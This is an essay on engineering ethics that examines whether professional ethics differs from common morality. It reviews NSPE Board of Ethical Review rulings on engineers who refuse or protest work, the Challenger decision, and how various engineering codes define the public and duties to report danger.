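The table for Ruth and Omar also fits two firms deciding what to charge. If both keep their fees high, each gets 3. If both cut them, each gets 1. If one undercuts the other, it takes the work and gets 4 while the other gets 0. So each firm has a reason to want a convention against price-cutting, and each benefits when the other keeps it. By the same reasoning used to argue that engineers should put safety first, the firms ought in fairness to keep their fees high, although their clients pay for it. The NSPE's old ban on competitive bidding was a convention of this kind.

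Davis has to exclude such cases some other way, and his definition of a profession does so by requiring morally permissible means and service to a moral ideal. Luegenbiehl and Davis give the example of a game that awards points for shooting passers-by, and knowing its rules would not justify playing it. They think it reasonable to suppose that a code of engineering ethics would contain nothing that people generally consider immoral, because an immoral rule would win little public support from other engineers. This is hard to reconcile with their reason for rejecting society's say-so, which was that public opinion had supported slavery. If most people can be wrong about slavery, then most engineers, and the public they answer to, can be wrong about a rule in a code. The first to notice will be an individual engineer whose own judgment goes against the convention.

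Byrne describes another way a professional body can go wrong. In 1982 the US Supreme Court upheld large damages against the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. The society had adopted wording on boiler safety recommended by an engineer with ties to an established company, and this helped the company drive a competitor out of business. The case is weak evidence about codes of ethics because the wording concerned boilers, but it shows that engineers who write standards together can be serving one of their employers.

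Byrne's most serious charge is that Davis tacitly assumes that a professional has no ethical constraints beyond the demands of the professional organization. This is too harsh on the teaching module, where Luegenbiehl and Davis write that people are not merely members of a profession and can't escape blame by showing that their profession told them to do what they did. Byrne has a better case on the effects of technology. According to his review, Davis holds that engineers are not to blame for disregarding the social consequences of labor-saving devices, because engineers can only guess at those consequences and society as a whole should deal with them. But an engineer who can foresee that a machine will put a particular town out of work is not guessing, and her profession does not excuse her from considering the effect on the town.

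Davis's explanation of Lund's mistake has a similar gap. He says Lund let down all the engineers who had helped build a practice that allows engineers to say no. That is true, and this unfairness to colleagues explains why Lund's decision was unprofessional, but it leaves out most of why the decision was wrong. Astronauts died, and the Presidential Commission found that the officials who made the final decision did not know about the engineers' continuing opposition. Exposing people to a serious danger while those in charge of their safety are missing the main warning is wrong by common morality, whatever engineers have agreed among themselves.

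### Rhodes on medicine

Private conscience can ignore a profession's values only if the profession has values beyond those everyone holds. Ladd denied that professions have such values. The most detailed argument that they do comes from medicine. In *Why not common morality?* (2019), the philosopher Rosamond Rhodes challenges the dominant view that medical ethics is ordinary morality applied to hospitals and offers seven counterexamples.

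In two of the examples, medicine makes good behavior compulsory. Most people may drink coffee and read the paper while others need help, but a nurse in a crowded emergency room may not. Most people may choose a holiday by horoscope, but a doctor must choose a treatment on scientific evidence. In three others, medicine forbids what ordinary life permits. People may pass on gossip, avoid those whose character they dislike, and sleep with any consenting adult, but doctors may not treat their patients this way. In the last two, medicine requires what ordinary morality forbids. Doctors must ask strangers about their bowels and drug use, and judge whether patients are competent to decide for themselves, sometimes treating them against their will. Rhodes mentions a patient who refuses surgery on a ruptured appendix for fear of being invaded by aliens.

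A defender of common morality can say that doctors have promised to behave in this way. Rhodes replies that a promise might turn something admirable into a duty, but she does not see how it could do the same for something forbidden. The reply is not quite convincing, because other facts can do this. Cutting somebody open is usually assault, but a surgeon may do it with the patient's consent. Ordinary morality also lets a passerby drag a delirious man out of traffic against his will. Rhodes shows that doctors have duties other people lack, but not that common morality cannot explain those duties once all the facts are considered.

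She also explains why medicine needs rules of its own. She uses "roles" for things anybody may do, such as baking bread or bringing up a child, whereas only doctors may perform surgery, prescribe poisons as cures and confine people who are a danger to others. Because nobody else has these powers, society needs a public statement of how doctors will use them, or patients could not trust doctors. Only doctors understand the work well enough to write the rules, so in her view the profession constructs its own ethics for itself.

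By this test, most engineering looks more like baking. Engineers have no power to detain people, and most American engineers work without a license. The clearest exception is the licensed engineer whose approval the law requires before a building goes up. Rhodes leaves open whether every profession has its own moral rules. Like the professionals in her examples, engineers do give up some ordinary freedoms. An engineer speaking in public, for instance, has to include relevant facts that a lobbyist may leave out. But no engineering code seems to require something that common morality forbids everyone else to do, so engineers have less reason than doctors to think of their ethics as a separate system.

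Rhodes's idea that a profession should write its own ethics is also risky for outsiders, as the bidding ban showed. *What is the foundation of medical ethics* rejects the view that medical ethics consists purely of norms that the health professions develop internally. Rhodes herself says society demands clear standards in return for the powers it grants, which gives outsiders some say in whether the standards are good enough.

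### A dilemma about special ethics

The philosophers Alan Tapper and Stephan Millett, in a short piece for the Australian association AAPAE, think that professional ethics faces a dilemma. If professions have a special ethics, it cannot be derived straightforwardly from general ethics. If they operate by general standards, professional ethics demands nothing more than everyday ethics. Roger Newham, who teaches nursing, starts from a similar assumption in *Professional morality is applied morality* (2023). Newham holds that there is no separate professional morality, whether its ground is morality or professional practice. Practice presumably fails as a ground because a practice by itself does not make anything moral.

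The principle of respect for autonomy holds that people should respect one another's right to make their own decisions. Medical ethicists use it to argue that the patient, not the doctor, has the final say about treatment. But the principle protects the doctor's autonomy as much as the patient's, so it can't by itself support a conclusion that favors the patient. *Is Professional Ethics Grounded in General Ethical Principles?* (Tapper and Millett, 2014) gives the full argument.

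Tapper and Millett try to repair the argument by adding a premise. One candidate is that people who know more owe special care to people who know less. They reply that markets don't work that way, and that superior knowledge hardly explains why an expert should defer to a client's wishes, since parents' greater knowledge is a reason for overruling their children. Another candidate is that the treatment happens to the patient's body. This is a good reason for asking the patient's permission, but Tapper and Millett note that engineers, accountants and lawyers don't usually work on their clients' bodies, and that a surgeon also runs risks, such as the loss of a reputation. They also consider promises, which bind one side and not the other, but the public expects the same conduct from professionals who never made one. They admit that someone might still find a premise that works, and leave that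 to others.

Davis's appeal to fairness may explain how engineers differ from their clients. The principle of fairness applies to everybody, but only engineers have claimed the title and benefited from what other engineers do to keep it trustworthy. Davis rejected promises for the same reason as Tapper and Millett, and he appealed to fairness instead.

Rules of the road work in a similar way. Nobody could deduce from common morality that people should drive on the left, but common morality forbids endangering others for no good reason, and driving on the right does that where everyone else drives on the left. The convention settles which side to drive on, and common morality gives drivers a reason to obey it. So a profession's ethics can demand more of its members than everyday ethics does without competing with common morality. Drivers also don't need to share a deep conviction about driving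 on the left, because it is enough that the rule is harmless and that others rely on it.

On this answer, a profession has values of its own only so far as its members have made them and keep them. Jane and Daniel won't agree on a rule about missiles, but they might both want a rule that lets any engineer turn down work she thinks is wrong, provided she gives notice and hands the work over properly. Daniel could need that rule if the firm sold the missile to the country his parents fled. The rule would still let him work on the missile, and the profession would support Jane's refusal even though her reason was personal. Whether engineers have a rule like this depends partly on how their professional societies have responded when a member refused.

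## How an engineering society has ruled on engineers who object

The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) has a long public record of such responses. It created its Board of Ethical Review in 1954 to advise on how the society's code applies to particular situations, and the Board has since published more than 650 opinions. The society's president appoints the Board's seven members, all licensed engineers. Engineers, officials and members of the public can submit real or hypothetical cases, and the Board bases its opinions on the facts it receives. NSPE calls the opinions advisory, so their influence depends on how far engineers and employers respect them.

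Case numbers begin with the year. NSPE warns in *Board of Ethical Review Cases*, the index to the collection, that opinions from before 1980 serve only historical purposes and may no longer be valid because the code and the law have changed. The Board still kept citing some of them, and two explain much of what it has said since.

### Cheap products and dangerous ones

In Case 61-10, the ABC Company was losing sales of a well-regarded product to cheaper, lower-quality competing products, and it told its engineers to redesign the product to sell for less. Some of the engineers thought this would mislead customers, who would expect the old quality from the brand name, and asked whether they should protest or refuse. In NSPE's *Quality of Product*, the Board answered that they should not question the company's decision, though they had to point out any safety hazard in the new design and could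 offer management their opinions. The Board thought that the society's canons governed individual engineers, not business decisions, and that management should weigh the risk of misleading the public.

That last step is hard to accept, because the engineers were objecting to deception, which common morality forbids, and the Board treated their objection as a disagreement about marketing. The current code requires engineers to avoid all conduct that deceives the public, so the Board might rule differently today. Much would depend on how the company labeled the new version.

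In a later case, an engineer at a company that made household products became the spokesman for a citizens' committee that campaigned against shoddy products. His supervisor, also an engineer, threatened to dismiss him, although he had never named his employer's products. According to NSPE, the Board cleared the engineer and found that the supervisor had violated the code. It also warned that the code could not protect engineers from punishment by their companies, because it applied to engineers, not companies.

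In Case 65-12, Company A designed some machinery and sent the plans to Company B, which was to build it. Company B's engineers found what they took to be miscalculations and concluded that the machinery might kill people near it. Company A's engineers insisted that it was safe, and Company B's managers told their engineers to go ahead.

The code at that time barred engineers from completing, signing or sealing unsafe plans, and Company B's engineers had done none of these things. In NSPE's account, the Board found it too narrow to limit the rule to those acts, because the rule was meant to keep engineers out of any work that endangers the public. The Board concluded that the engineers should refuse to work on the machinery as long as they believed it was unsafe, even if they lost their jobs. Since both groups seemed honest, it suggested asking an impartial body of experts to decide who was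 right.

The duty depended on what the engineers believed, as conscience does. But their belief was about a machine, and other engineers could check it, whereas technical experts could not settle whether Jane is right about war.

When the Board summarized this case in 1982 and again in 1992, it wrote that the engineers had been "ethically justified in refusing." In its 1965 opinion, however, it had told them they should refuse. An engineer who read only the summaries would think that refusing was optional.

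### Wasted money and polluted air

The engineer in Case 82-5 reviewed subcontractors' plans for a large defense company. He told his managers that one subcontractor's work was causing excessive cost and delay, and he wanted it redesigned. They disagreed, put a critical memorandum in his file, and later placed him on three months' probation with a warning that he might lose his job. He kept pressing and asked the Board whether he had a duty or a right to continue, or to report the matter to the authorities.

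According to NSPE, the Board decided that dismissing the question because nobody was in danger would be too narrow, since large amounts of public spending affect the public's welfare. It still found that the engineer had no duty to keep objecting, only an ethical right to do so "as a matter of personal conscience." It added that whistleblowers often lose their jobs, and that even those who eventually win in court or in politics have a hard time.

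This reasoning is not entirely consistent. The paramount clause covers the public's welfare as well as its safety, so if wasted defense money is a matter of welfare, the engineer seems to have had a duty after all. The Board may have relied on a narrower rule that requires engineers to notify others when somebody overrules them in circumstances "that endanger life or property." In practice, the Board treated an engineer's duty as much more binding for physical danger than for other harms to welfare.

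Ten years later, the Board used the 1982 case to define the limits of conscience. In NSPE's *Public Welfare*, an opinion on Case 92-4, a state environmental engineer is told to draw up a construction permit for a power plant quickly and avoid technical "hang-ups." He believes the plant needs outside scrubbers to reduce its sulfur dioxide emissions and that a permit without them would break federal air pollution standards. His superior thinks mixing limestone with the coal will remove 90 percent of the sulfur dioxide and satisfy the rules. The state licensing board tells the engineer he could lose his license if he prepares an unlawful permit. He refuses to prepare it, and his department authorizes the permit anyway.

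The Board held that the case concerned public health and safety, not personal conscience. It would have been unethical for the engineer to issue the permit. Withdrawing from the project would also have been unethical, because the public needs qualified engineers who will "stick to their guns." He did not have to alert the authorities, but only because the press had covered the dispute and the state was already investigating.

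So an engineer with a purely personal objection may step aside, while one who sees a danger to the public may have to stay and resist. How this fits with Case 65-12, which told engineers to withdraw, is unclear. The most likely explanation is that a state engineer's refusal to approve a permit is an official obstacle, which disappears if he leaves. But the Board did not say this, and it ended by praising him for dissociating himself from the project.

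### The Army Reserve engineer and the irrigation intern

The Board's strongest statement about conscience comes from Case 06-8. The Army was mobilizing a private engineer from its Reserve to work as a design engineer. He knew that military law would govern him and exempt him from civil liability, but he believed that his obligations as a professional engineer still applied. The Board considered whether the code of ethics still bound him. According to NSPE, the Board viewed following one's conscience as a fundamental human right that neither civil nor military authority can take away. That right covers an engineer's conscience as informed by the code, but is not limited to it.

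The Board allowed him to do much less. He could raise professional concerns within the chain of command, but he generally could not resign or report to anyone outside it. The Board concluded that he still had obligations under the code, but military law effectively regulated his behavior and a decision of conscience "may have repercussions." The right that no authority can cancel therefore does not protect him from punishment. Because he had not described any order he objected to, the Board did not have to say what he should do if he received one.

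In Case 22-10, an engineer intern named Wasser actually refused an assignment. He was new to Cutting Edge Engineering, which was working on a resort in a semi-arid part of the southwestern United States. Jaylani, an engineer and principal at the firm, asked him to sketch the details of the traditional irrigation system that the landscape architect had specified for the golf course. Wasser responded with a formal memorandum citing a study that predicted a lower water table, three of the United Nations Sustainable Development Goals, and the provision on sustainable development in NSPE's own code.

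That provision says engineers "are encouraged" to follow the principles of sustainable development, while the code says they "shall" act as faithful agents. According to NSPE, the Board relied heavily on this difference. It found the irrigation system legal and the firm's acceptance of the work ethical, so Wasser had no duty to refuse. His refusal as a matter of personal conviction was "ethically permissible, but extreme," and he probably lost his job because of it.

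The Board would have preferred that Wasser use his knowledge to propose alternatives such as harvesting rainwater, which could have served both the client and his own ideals. It argued that suggesting options informs the client in a way that refusing or quitting does not. This is sensible, although his memorandum had presumably informed the firm. The Board also wrote that if the client still insisted on the traditional system, Wasser must complete the task, which contradicts its finding that he could refuse.

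Wasser's case would look stronger under the present ASCE code, which ranks responsibilities to the natural and built environment above those to clients. The Board acknowledged that it was interpreting only the NSPE code. His refusal may thus be extreme by NSPE standards but closer to ordinary by ASCE standards.

### Engineer Z and the munitions equipment

NSPE's Case 25-1, *Design of Safe and Lethal Munitions Handling Equipment*, is the Board's closest case to Jane's situation. It concerns Engineer Z, who has recently joined a private engineering firm. A munitions manufacturer has hired the firm to design equipment for moving, positioning and loading live shells, bombs and missiles. Z specifies the logic of the safety interlocks, which prevent the equipment from operating in unsafe conditions, and supervises the testing of prototypes. According to the project documents, the equipment should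 protect the technicians who handle munitions and allow the military to use munitions in combat faster and more reliably.

During design reviews, Z begins to reflect on these aims. Z emails the firm's leaders, promising to finish the project and asking to move afterward to a team that does no munitions work. The Board considered whether Z could ethically work on the project knowing both its aims, and whether Z could ethically announce a refusal to do such work in the future.

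The Board found little precedent. Besides the 1982 protest about waste, it found two other cases from the defense industry. In one, an engineer had to certify that arms storage rooms and racks met regulations. In the other, a retired defense official learned that his new company was not performing a test as its contract required. Neither engineer objected to weapons as such, and only Case 06-8 had touched on conscience and military work.

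The Board then went through the code. The paramount clause supports protecting the technicians, and Z acts as a faithful agent by finishing the project. The Board also cited provisions on honesty, honorable conduct, community service and sustainable development, which have less bearing on the case. It cited the duty to advise an employer when a project will not succeed as well, but that fits Z badly because Z is troubled that the equipment will work.

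The most important provision was probably Section II.4.a, which requires engineers to disclose conflicts of interest that could influence their judgment or the quality of their services. Neighboring provisions cover matters such as taking payment from two parties for the same work. The Board applied the section to Z's conscience and described the email as the disclosure of a conflicting interest.

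The Board's approach makes practical sense because the firm should know about anything that might affect the work. An engineer who hopes that nobody will ever use a weapon may unintentionally test it less carefully, and technicians will be relying on Z's interlocks. The approach also means that an engineer who speaks up is following the code, so her employer can't fairly call that disloyal.

But a moral objection is quite different from a financial interest. An engineer who owns shares in a supplier has a reason to recommend its parts whether or not they are good. Z's objection is a judgment about the project, and it might be correct. A firm that treats the objection as a conflicting interest has to manage it but never has to answer it. The section would apply equally to Daniel, who wants the missile built so much that he might overlook its faults, yet nobody would expect him to send such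 an email.

The Board also suggested, drawing on the irrigation case, that Z might save more lives by staying, but the comparison is weak. Wasser could look for a design that gave the resort its golf course and used less water, whereas Z's client is paying partly for faster and more reliable loading. Z could make the equipment safer for technicians, which is worth doing, but that would not help the people the munitions are meant to hit.

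The Board said that ideally the firm would agree to the request. If the firm chose to continue munitions work and could not accommodate Z, Z would "likely be compelled to resign" and look for another job. The Board noted that some people might disagree with Z and cited the duty to treat everyone with dignity, respect and fairness, but it did not conclude that the firm's engineers had to find Z other work.

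The Board found that Z's notice was ethical, which answered the second question, but it answered the first only in part. It said Z could ethically work on equipment intended to protect personnel, and could also choose, as a matter of conscience, not to help design equipment that makes lethal force more effective. The question had asked about both aims, but the Board never ruled on whether an engineer who does help make lethal force more effective acts ethically. It remarked that some engineers choose to build weapons and others do not, and that Z should faithfully follow conscience either way. In a footnote, it said it was not deciding on the ethics of war or on an engineer's decision about it.

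Jane and Daniel could each cite this opinion to support their own choice. It would be less useful to a new engineer on the missile project who has not yet formed a conviction, because she would learn that she may follow her conscience but not what to consider in forming it.

The Board is much firmer about how an engineer may object. In NSPE's *Silent Dissent*, Case 25-6, a manager gives Engineer Y some prints for an aircraft fuel tank and asks for a modified version. Y strongly suspects the prints belong to another company, so Y files them away, tells the manager the work is under way, and starts looking for another job. Y then leaves without telling anyone about the suspicion or that the work was never started. The Board considered the suspicion reasonable but found both the lie and the silent departure unethical. It said Y should have raised the concern at once, recorded the reasons for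 refusing and, if necessary, reported the matter, a standard that Z's email met.

### Where the code gives an answer

The table groups the rulings by whether the engineer had to object and whether the engineer was free to object. It leaves out Case 06-8, in which nobody had yet refused anything.

| Case | What the engineer objected to | Duty to refuse or protest? | Permission to refuse or protest? |
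|---|---|---|---|
| 61-10 | A cheaper product that might mislead buyers | No | Only to offer opinions to management |
| 65-12 | Machinery that might kill people nearby | Yes | Yes |
| 82-5 | Waste of defense money | No | Yes, as a matter of conscience |
| 92-4 | A permit that would allow unlawful pollution | Yes | Yes |
| 22-10 | Wasteful irrigation in a dry region | No | Yes, but refusing was extreme |
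| 25-1 | Equipment that makes lethal force more effective | The Board did not say | Yes, as a matter of conscience |

When public health or safety is at stake, the Board finds a duty in the code and expects engineers to risk their jobs to fulfill it. Otherwise, it usually leaves the decision to the individual engineer. It did not say in any of these cases that an employer must keep an engineer who refuses.

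### Failure to guide, or room to disagree

This pattern can look like a failure by the profession. Riley and Lambrinidou (2015) observe in *Canons against Cannons?* that engineering societies have said little about immoral or illegal military uses of engineering. By contrast, the American Psychological Association prohibited its members in 2009 from using their expertise to facilitate torture, and the British Medical Association condemned the use of drugs as weapons in a 2007 report. Riley and Lambrinidou argue that engineers without such direction have to define the public good for themselves and may assume that whatever they do serves society.

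Riley and Lambrinidou also recall a satirical example by Langdon Winner, a philosopher of technology, in which an engineer must decide whether to blow the whistle on the toxic paint on a cruise missile. Students who discuss the paint need not ask whether anyone should build the missile. The older defense cases are similar, since they concern costs, storage racks and a test that did not follow the contract. The Board confronted lethal force in 2025, ten years after Riley and Lambrinidou wrote, but declined to judge it.

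Their more serious challenge concerns whose safety the paramount clause protects. In Engineer Z's case, the Board applied the clause to the technicians who load the munitions but did not ask whether it also protects the people on whom the munitions will fall, some of whom may be civilians. If it does, Z's objection is partly about public safety, and on the Board's usual approach the code should provide an answer. By treating the objection as a matter of conscience, the Board had already taken a position on who counts as the public, even though it said it was not judging war.

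Stepback and Valle (2024) object in *Engineering Ethics and Unionization* that the Board interprets the code but never criticizes it. If the code required polka dots at work, they argue, the Board would have to call any other clothing unethical. They also think its interpretations favor employers. In 1962 the Board declared that an engineer with a "union-minded" attitude could not be a faithful agent, and from 1964 until 2001 the code banned strikes and picketing. In Case 84-6, an engineer running for the state legislature joined a picket line at a plant where three workers had died within a year, holding a sign that accused the company of "callous disregard" for its workers. The Board found against him, partly because he had not investigated the deaths or spoken to management.

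The charge is fair for the union cases. These rulings also discouraged engineers from joining the kind of organization that could have supported a colleague who refused, as the example of Ruth and Omar requires. But Stepback and Valle chose cases about unions, an issue on which NSPE had campaigned since its early years. In Case 65-12 and the power plant case, the Board sided with engineers against their superiors, and in the household products case it condemned a supervisor for threatening one. Its record suggests that it respects employers' authority until somebody is in physical danger, and that it is also hostile to unions.

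A defender of the Board can say that it rightly leaves questions about war to individuals. Engineers know more than most people about whether a machine will injure its operators, but they have no special knowledge of whether a war is just. Riley and Lambrinidou quote the philosopher Carl Mitcham, who says that nothing in engineering education makes engineers distinctly competent to judge what is good for human use. They conclude that engineering needs a clearer moral vision, but the same observation is a reason for an engineering society not to decide such questions for its members. Any rule about the missile would also force either Jane or Daniel to act against a considered conviction.

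This is a good defense of the Board's refusal to rule on war in general, but it is less convincing on particular weapons and practices. The psychologists could forbid their members to help with torture without first deciding whether any war is just, and NSPE could do the same for work on weapons that international law bans. Jane and Daniel might both support such a rule.

A society can also change what it treats as a duty and what it leaves to conscience. In Case 05-4, decided before NSPE's code mentioned sustainable development, an engineer did not volunteer that a commercial development could increase traffic, noise and air pollution. The Board found nothing unethical in this and left the balance to professional judgment. NSPE added the sustainability provision in July 2007, and in Case 07-6 the Board found it unethical to leave a threat to a bird species out of a report on developing wetlands.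 The Board later described the change as a shift away from individual judgment as the final authority. The provision explains only part of the change, because the 2007 ruling relied on the duty to include relevant information in reports.

Leaving engineers free to disagree also does little for Z if an engineer who objects to designing munitions may have to resign while one who is happy to do it can stay at the firm. The Board could reduce this imbalance without taking a position on war. In the household products case, it applied the code to an engineer who supervised another, even though the code did not bind their company. It could likewise have told any engineers among Z's managers to move Z to other work if any was available.

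## What specific and usable guidance requires, and whether codes supply it

The Board of Ethical Review told Company B's engineers to refuse work on machinery they thought unsafe, and told Engineer Z to follow conscience. Only the machinery engineers learned what to do, and practicing engineers want more answers like theirs. On the blog of Britain's Institution of Civil Engineers (ICE), Norman Chan imagines a client who wants 50 meters of retaining wall, in ordinary reinforced concrete, for a highway that will destroy many square kilometers of rainforest. Chan asks whether an engineer should take the job, whether it matters if the wall is five kilometers long, and where "the line" lies. Chan doesn't know, and other engineers mostly answered that somebody else would build the wall anyway.

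Chan concludes that the answer lies within us all, but also asks whether the ICE could produce a toolkit, which engineers would not need if they already had the answer.

### Four tests

Critics who complain that the personal-values approach gives no guidance rarely state how much guidance would be enough. A reasonable version of the demand has four parts:

1. The guidance picks out some acts and rules out others.
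2. It fits the decisions engineers face, with the time and information they have.
3. Other people can check whether an engineer followed it.
4. An engineer who follows it knows what to do next.

Guidance can meet the demand without identifying a single right answer. A building regulation that sets a minimum strength for a floor beam is specific, even though thousands of different beams would satisfy it. Guidance can also pass the tests and be wrong, as Huck Finn's conscience was when it told him to turn in Jim, who had escaped slavery.

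The ability to check matters to engineers as well as to the people who supervise them. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Engineering ethics in practice* (2011) drew on a survey that 77 engineers answered in 2009. One wrote that the problem is often "knowing when you have done enough", and that guidance from a respected body would make decisions easier to defend.

Much of engineering involves deciding how much risk is acceptable, who counts as the public, and whom to tell about a danger. Lund faced all three questions on the night before the Challenger launch. The rule "be honest" forbade him to tell NASA that tests had shown the O-rings to be safe in the cold, and anyone with the test data could have detected that lie. But the rule didn't settle the three questions. An honest engineer can report a serious risk accurately and still recommend taking it. Honesty also doesn't determine whose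 safety comes first, or whether he must seek out the astronauts and warn them.

"Follow your values" gives different results for different engineers. Jane's pacifism rules out working on the missile, and her colleagues can check whether she stuck to it. Values about risk vary and are hard to check. A designer who rides a motorcycle without a helmet may sincerely think people worry too much about accidents, and the users of his elevators can't know this. One engineer tells her boss about a problem out of loyalty, while another tells a newspaper out of a sense of justice. Each may have a clear answer, but the people who depend on them can't predict it.

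### What three codes would have told Lund

Luegenbiehl and Davis test the codes of the time in a similar way, by imagining Lund reading them to find out whether he may weigh the interests of his company and its client against seven lives.

He begins with the code of ABET, which accredits American engineering courses and had inherited the Engineers' Council's canons of 1977. Only the paramount clause and the faithful-agent duty seem relevant. The families watching from the beach were members of the public, but the astronauts worked for Thiokol's client, so it is not obvious that they were. The faithful-agent duty is no clearer, since it could mean doing what the client asks or what is good for the client. These conflicted here, because NASA wanted to launch and the launch was a disaster for NASA.

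The IEEE code of the time put protecting the public ahead of engineers' duty to an employer, since it limited only the duty to an employer to what was consistent with the rest of the code. But it did not define "the public" either.

The NSPE code was longer and helped a little more. If someone overruled Lund and this endangered the public, he had to inform "the appropriate authority", which might be someone outside both Thiokol and NASA. The code also tied safety to accepted standards. That would have helped with an ordinary joint, but this use of O-rings was so new that no manual covered it.

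Luegenbiehl and Davis think that an older NSPE rule would have made Lund's duty clear. Canon 11 of the 1954 code told engineers to guard against conditions "dangerous or threatening to life, limb or property" in work for which they were responsible. It did not mention the public, so nobody would have had to ask whether astronauts were part of the public. Luegenbiehl and Davis suggest that the rule may have disappeared because the drafters thought the paramount clause made it redundant, or because they decided it was too much to ask engineers to look after their clients' employees as well.

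Another old canon supports their point. Canon 4, reprinted in an early NSPE opinion, called for due regard for the life and health of "public and employees" affected by the work. But Canon 11 would not have been enough to guide Lund. Every rocket launch threatens life and limb, so "guard against" cannot mean "eliminate", and the canon doesn't set an acceptable level of risk.

The current NSPE code is closer to the old wording than the version Lund might have read was. Its rule for engineers whose judgment is overruled covers danger to "life or property". That plainly includes the astronauts' lives, although the provision appears under a heading about the public. The rule fits Boisjoly better than Lund, because managers overruled Boisjoly, whereas Lund changed his own mind. Boisjoly's employer already knew of the danger, so his duty under the rule would have depended on which outside authority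 was "appropriate".

### Who the public are

Since the codes left "public" undefined, Luegenbiehl and Davis worked out a definition. They read the word in the light of what its authors could reasonably have meant, just as a reader takes "bachelor" to mean an unmarried man in a marriage law and a graduate in the instructions for a college ceremony. The authors here are engineers, whom they assume to be rational. Such people want to be sure that other engineers won't endanger them or those they care about, but they don't want a rule that makes engineering impossible. Luegenbiehl and Davis test four meanings against these aims:

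- If "the public" means everyone, a danger counts only when it falls on all people more or less equally. Fumes that harm only children or people with bad lungs would not count, so the rule would protect hardly anybody.
- If it means anyone at all, engineers may never put a single person at risk, and there could be no airplanes, mountain tunnels or chemical plants.
- If it means people who are vulnerable because they lack information, technical knowledge or time to deliberate, the rule protects those who cannot protect themselves and still allows engineers to work.
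- If it means those vulnerable people minus the employees of the client or employer, the reason must be that employees accept risk in return for pay. But employees who don't know about a risk can't ask for more money to take it.

They choose the third meaning, under which whether someone belongs to the public depends on the particular danger. The astronauts knew about the ice on the boosters and could have called off the launch because of it, so they were not part of the public with respect to the ice. They were part of the public with respect to the O-rings, because nobody had told them about them. Lund could therefore acceptably have either refused approval or insisted that somebody brief the astronauts and let them decide.

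This guidance is specific. It rules out what Lund did, fits a decision he had to make within half an hour, and lets an investigator check whether anyone had briefed the crew. But it comes from several pages of argument about the code, and Lund would not have found it in the code itself.

The definition also leaves gaps. Suppose people living below a weak dam have read the inspection report but can't afford to move. They have enough information, knowledge and time, so strictly speaking they don't belong to the public, though they are as helpless as anyone. Luegenbiehl and Davis say an employee must be able to avoid a risk before she can consent to it, and the definition needs the same condition for everybody else.

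The town that Jane's missile might hit is a harder case. Its civilians have no information and no time, so they are members of the public under the definition, and Jane's objection partly concerns public safety. But the argument for the definition is that engineers want protection for themselves and those they care about, which gives an engineer much less reason to protect an enemy's town than her own. To bring the enemy's civilians under the paramount clause, she would have to argue from common morality, which forbids harming strangers whether or not one cares about them.

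### What the associations mean by the public good

If the codes don't explain whom they protect, the societies might do so elsewhere. In *Science, Business, and Public good*, Rottmann (2025) compared the origin stories, vision statements and mission statements on the websites of eight engineering associations in the United States and Canada. Two of the associations cover all engineers, and the others cover civil, mining and biomedical engineering.

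Rottmann found that none of the associations' origin stories helped explain what it means to put the public first. The most common theme in their vision and mission statements, present in six associations, was promoting the industry or the profession's image. Five associations linked new knowledge and good practice to benefits for humanity. The Canadian Society for Civil Engineering listed improving the public's perception of the profession among its aims. Civil engineers stressed safety and sustainability, mining engineers stressed responsible industrial development, and biomedical engineers stressed health. Rottmann concludes that the associations treat the public mainly as an audience to win over, or as people who will benefit when industry innovates.

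A mission statement is a sentence or two of publicity, and few people would expect it to define "the public". Rottmann acknowledges that these texts don't answer the question directly. She did not analyze the codes clause by clause, so her findings do not show that the codes are empty. They do suggest that engineers who are unsure what the paramount clause means will get no help from their society's mission statement.

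### The clauses now in force

Codes differ more on the three questions than their shared wording suggests. NCEES's *Summary of US Engineering Societies' Codes of Ethics* (2019), a handout from the national council of licensing boards, puts many of them side by side. The table uses it for the codes of the IEEE and the nuclear, petroleum and transportation engineers, which may have changed since. For comparison, the last row gives the architects' rule on unsafe buildings, from the American Institute of Architects' *2026 Code of Ethics and Professional Conduct* (2026).

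| Code | Whose safety | How much risk | Whom to tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSPE | The public; "life or property" when somebody overrules an engineer | Whatever applicable standards allow | Employer or client, and other appropriate authority |
| ASCE | The public first; people in the workplace under "Peers", the last group | No level given | Client or employer; appropriate authorities about misconduct, where public safety requires it |
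| IEEE | The public | No level given | Nobody named, but disclosure must be prompt |
| American Nuclear Society | The public and fellow workers | No level given | Employer, client or any appropriate authority |
| Society of Petroleum Engineers | The public | "As low as reasonably practicable" | Employer or client, and subordinates; then perhaps others |
| Institute of Transportation Engineers | The public; anyone whose life or limb is in danger | No level given | Whoever is responsible for the work |
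| American Institute of Architects | The public, in the finished building | Whatever building law allows | Employer or client, then the building inspector |

The transportation engineers' code keeps the rule that NSPE dropped, in almost the same words. It would have covered the astronauts, but it requires only "due regard" for public safety, while most of the other codes use the word "paramount".

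The architects' rule is the most exact about whom to tell. If a client or employer makes a decision that breaks the law and will seriously reduce the safety of the finished building, the architect must advise against it, refuse to consent, and report it to the building inspector unless there is another way to resolve the matter. An architect can act on this rule, but it applies only to violations of building law. A similar rule for rockets would not have helped Lund, because no law specified how cold an O-ring could be.

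An early NSPE opinion shows how a ruling can make a vague clause more exact without narrowing it too much. A company's automated transit system had failed its final tests, and managers shipped it without telling the client. The Board said that the engineer in charge should first exhaust every appeal within the company, then tell the company that he intended to go further, and then inform the client and the responsible authorities. This gives the engineer a sequence of steps that the code itself lacks, but following them takes time, and Thiokol's engineers had one night before the Challenger launch.

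### Long codes and short ones

Luegenbiehl and Davis give both sides of an old dispute about how long a code of ethics should be. A short code is easy to remember and to pin on a wall. It is also easier to get approved, because general wording hides disagreements. A long code can deal with special circumstances and state exceptions, and it makes engineers less likely to discover a disagreement when the discovery would do the most harm. Lawyers and accountants chose long codes, while doctors and social workers chose short ones.

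Their example is Jade Glitz, who sits on the national board of her engineering society. The society's president, Harold Takumm, tells her that he got his start by paying off a state official and has been paying officials ever since. If the society has adopted ABET's detailed guidelines, she can easily find out what to do. One guideline bans payments to secure work, and another requires engineers to inform the proper authority in writing if they have reason to believe that somebody has broken the guidelines. She should therefore write to the society's ethics committee and to a prosecutor in Takumm's state.

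With only a short code, Glitz must work out whether bribery threatens the public's welfare. Luegenbiehl and Davis suggest that she imagine a society in which engineers may openly buy contracts. The best-qualified engineers would win fewer contracts there, so public works would become more dangerous. She would also have to see that stopping Takumm alone would achieve little, because he says most consultants in his state pay bribes too. This reasoning again leads her to the prosecutor. But it has several steps, and Glitz, who likes Takumm, could easily stop at one that spares him.

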